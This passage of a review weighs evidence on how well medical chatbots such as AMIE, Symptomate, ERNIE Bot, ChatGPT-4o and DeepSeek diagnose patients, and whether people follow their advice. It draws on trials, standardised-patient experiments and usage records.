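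The 90% may be somewhat too high because the final diagnosis was not independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement with no test to confirm it, and the researchers had sent AMIE's list to the doctor beforehand. In 57% of survey responses from doctors who had read the material, the doctor said it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the appointment. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in the cases without a confirming test, but the difference was not significant.

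The study compared AMIE only with the doctors who saw the same patients, and had no group of patients who went without AMIE. Physicians who did not know whose work they were rating found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the proposed care, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had a considerable advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

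A physician also watched each conversation by video call and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. No physician stopped a conversation, though they added a remark in three, once to rule out an emergency and once to explain when to seek emergency care. With 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. It could be higher among the general public, because clinic staff had screened out people who seemed to need emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who had only a phone to chat on.

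The patients differed from actors in several ways. Two had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had many medicines to list. Patients also rated AMIE's conversation lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Studies with actors may therefore overestimate how much people will trust a chatbot.

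Asking more questions did not always improve AMIE's diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini to score AMIE's working list of diagnoses after each turn. In conversations where AMIE reached the right diagnosis, its list was already much more accurate after the first turn, and it kept improving. In the other conversations, further turns did not improve the list, but AMIE still became more confident. Some of those cases may have been harder, but this is a reason not to assume that an interview will correct a poor early list.

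The study provides little evidence about disposition because every patient already had an appointment and only the researchers received AMIE's care plans. It cannot show whether AMIE would have sent the right people to hospital, or whether those people would have gone.

### The Symptomate records

Symptomate, a free symptom checker from the company Infermedica, offers a much larger sample of people using a product unsupervised. For part of 2025, visitors to its English site could choose between a questionnaire and a chatbot. Both used the same medical engine to select questions and recommend a level of care. In the chatbot, an LLM translated what people typed into terms the engine could use.

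*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at the company, compared 100,533 completed questionnaires with 16,357 completed chats. The median chat took 8 minutes 21 seconds, almost twice as long as the questionnaire, and recorded 36 symptoms and risk factors, compared with 32 for the questionnaire. Part of this difference came from the design. For example, the chatbot asked an open question about recent changes in the person's life, which probably explains why 13.3% of its users reported a stressful situation, compared with 1.0% for the questionnaire.

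Only 54% of people who started a chat reached a recommendation, compared with 73% of those who started the questionnaire. Paid trials tend to miss the higher dropout from longer conversations, because volunteers have to finish to be paid.

After giving its recommendation, Symptomate asked people what they intended to do. The table gives the share who planned to follow the advice.

| Recommended care | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
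|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Consultation | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| All levels | 34.3% | 29.2% |

The chatbot appears to have been more persuasive for the mildest and the most serious cases, but this is weak evidence that conversation helps. People chose which tool to use, and 31.2% of those who finished a chat answered the question, compared with 5.9% of those who finished the questionnaire. Including people who dropped out earlier, about 17% of those who started a chat and 4% of those who started the questionnaire answered it. Those who answered may have been more inclined to take the advice than those who didn't.

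The low rates of planning to follow urgent advice are more striking than the difference between the tools. Of the chatbot users who responded after being advised to call an ambulance, almost nine in ten did not plan to call one. The Oxford participants, who were role-playing, also tended to choose less urgent care than their scenarios required, so this problem does not seem to be limited to people with nothing at stake.

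Some of these people may have been right to ignore the advice, since no clinician reviewed it. Others may have planned to drive to hospital, which would presumably not count as following advice to call an ambulance. Visitors to a free website may also have entered invented symptoms to try it out. Marecka and colleagues had no information on where users lived, what care would have cost them or what they did next.

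### Trained actors in China

Standardised patients are healthy people trained to present the same illness in the same way to different doctors. They let researchers compare chatbots and doctors in live conversation without putting a sick person at risk.

In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025), two such actors consulted ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, 384 times. The actors presented either asthma or unstable angina, a form of heart disease that can lead to a heart attack. They opened with the main complaint, gave scripted answers to any questions, and asked for a diagnosis at the end. In February 2025, eight actors took the same cases to primary care providers in the city of Luohe, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

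| | Primary care providers | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | ERNIE Bot 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 40 | 40 | 40 | 384 |
| Essential questions and tests covered | 37.1% | 53.3% | 64.6% | 20.3% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 77.3% |
| At least one correct drug | 10.0% | 100% | 100% | 94.3% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35.0% | 92.5% | 100% | 91.9% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 20.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

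*Patient-Facing AI Chatbots vs Primary Care Physicians* reports a larger experiment in Henan province that used the same two illnesses and had similar results. Physicians made the right diagnosis in 30.6% of 248 consultations, compared with 94.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 99.2% for DeepSeek R1.

The scoring favoured the chatbots, because an answer counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis, however many wrong ones came with it. When the Henan researchers counted only the first diagnosis, ChatGPT-4o's score fell to 76.2% and DeepSeek's to 87.5%, while the physicians' stayed at 30.6%. The marking of angina was also strict. "Myocardial ischemia", a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, counted as wrong, although it causes the pain of angina. That strictness cannot explain the result for asthma, which the physicians identified in only 4.8% of consultations.

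In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% of conversations. It scored 92.5% and 94.0% with actors in the Chinese experiments, which suggests that it could do much better with a user who answered its questions fully. The comparison is rough because those experiments covered just two illnesses, both with textbook symptoms. ERNIE Bot diagnosed 78.1% of the asthma cases correctly after covering only 5.1% of the essential questions and tests, so the opening complaint may have revealed much of the diagnosis.

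The actors had memorised scripts checked by senior clinicians, so they had no trouble recalling or describing symptoms, and they did not have to decide what to do afterwards. The researchers scored diagnoses, drugs and tests, but not how urgently the chatbot told the person to seek care, although unstable angina needs prompt hospital treatment. The experiments are good evidence of what chatbots can do with a cooperative patient, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people would act on the advice.

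They do reveal a risk that the Oxford trial did not measure, which is that a patient who acted on all of a chatbot's advice would often ask for unnecessary tests and take unsuitable drugs. The advice also varied with medically irrelevant details. ERNIE Bot prescribed an average of 4.45 drugs to actors posing as well-off patients and 3.73 to those posing as poor patients.

### What happened to patients' care

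The month-long trial in *Directional AI Advice*, at a hospital in Sichuan, compared patients of the same doctors with and without access to a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17.1% of the patients with access used it. Two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. The researchers analysed 1,192 exchanges from before 956 visits, an average of just over one per visit, so most users gave the chatbot little chance to ask them anything, unlike the patients in Google's supervised study.

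The chatbot's advice favoured tests over medication. It recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, but attached warnings to most mentions of medication. Patients with access to the chatbot were also 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from an average of 23%.

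Newer chatbots might well have a similar effect. When the researchers sent patients' opening messages to six general models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all six recommended tests far more freely than drugs.

The averages include the many patients who never opened the chatbot. Adjusting for them gives a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests among those who used it. These are very large effects for what was usually a single exchange. The adjustment assumes that the offer and the message encouraging people to accept it had no effect on patients who didn't use the chatbot.

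Fewer prescriptions could mean less overtreatment or more untreated illness. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was marginally significant, and some patients may have sought care elsewhere.

In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of respondents with access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference in how often the two groups bought their medicines or completed their tests. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about stated intentions, including those of Symptomate's users.

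*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial, of 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China. Patients received usual care or, before seeing a specialist, gave their history to a chatbot, alone or with help from staff. Consultations averaged 4.4 minutes with usual care and a little over three when patients used the chatbot alone.

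There is much less evidence on whether people seek care in the first place. *Patient Perspectives on the Usefulness of an Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Symptom Checker*, a survey that predates LLM chatbots, asked people what they had done after using a symptom checker. Of 26 people the checker had advised to go to an emergency department, 14 (54%) went. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 35% to 71%. Almost all the respondents had health coverage, which may have made them more likely to go.

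According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study by Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. But advice to sleep more, for example, is easier to follow than advice to go to A&E at night, and such reports do not show whether the advice was right.

No published study seems to have followed users of a general chatbot from a new symptom at home through the care they sought to their later health. One obstacle is anonymity. Sutter Health, a California hospital network, put Ada's symptom checker on its website in 2019, but researchers could not link the sessions to medical records because users were anonymous, according to *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker*. Products such as ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's records, could make such a study easier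 if users agreed to take part.
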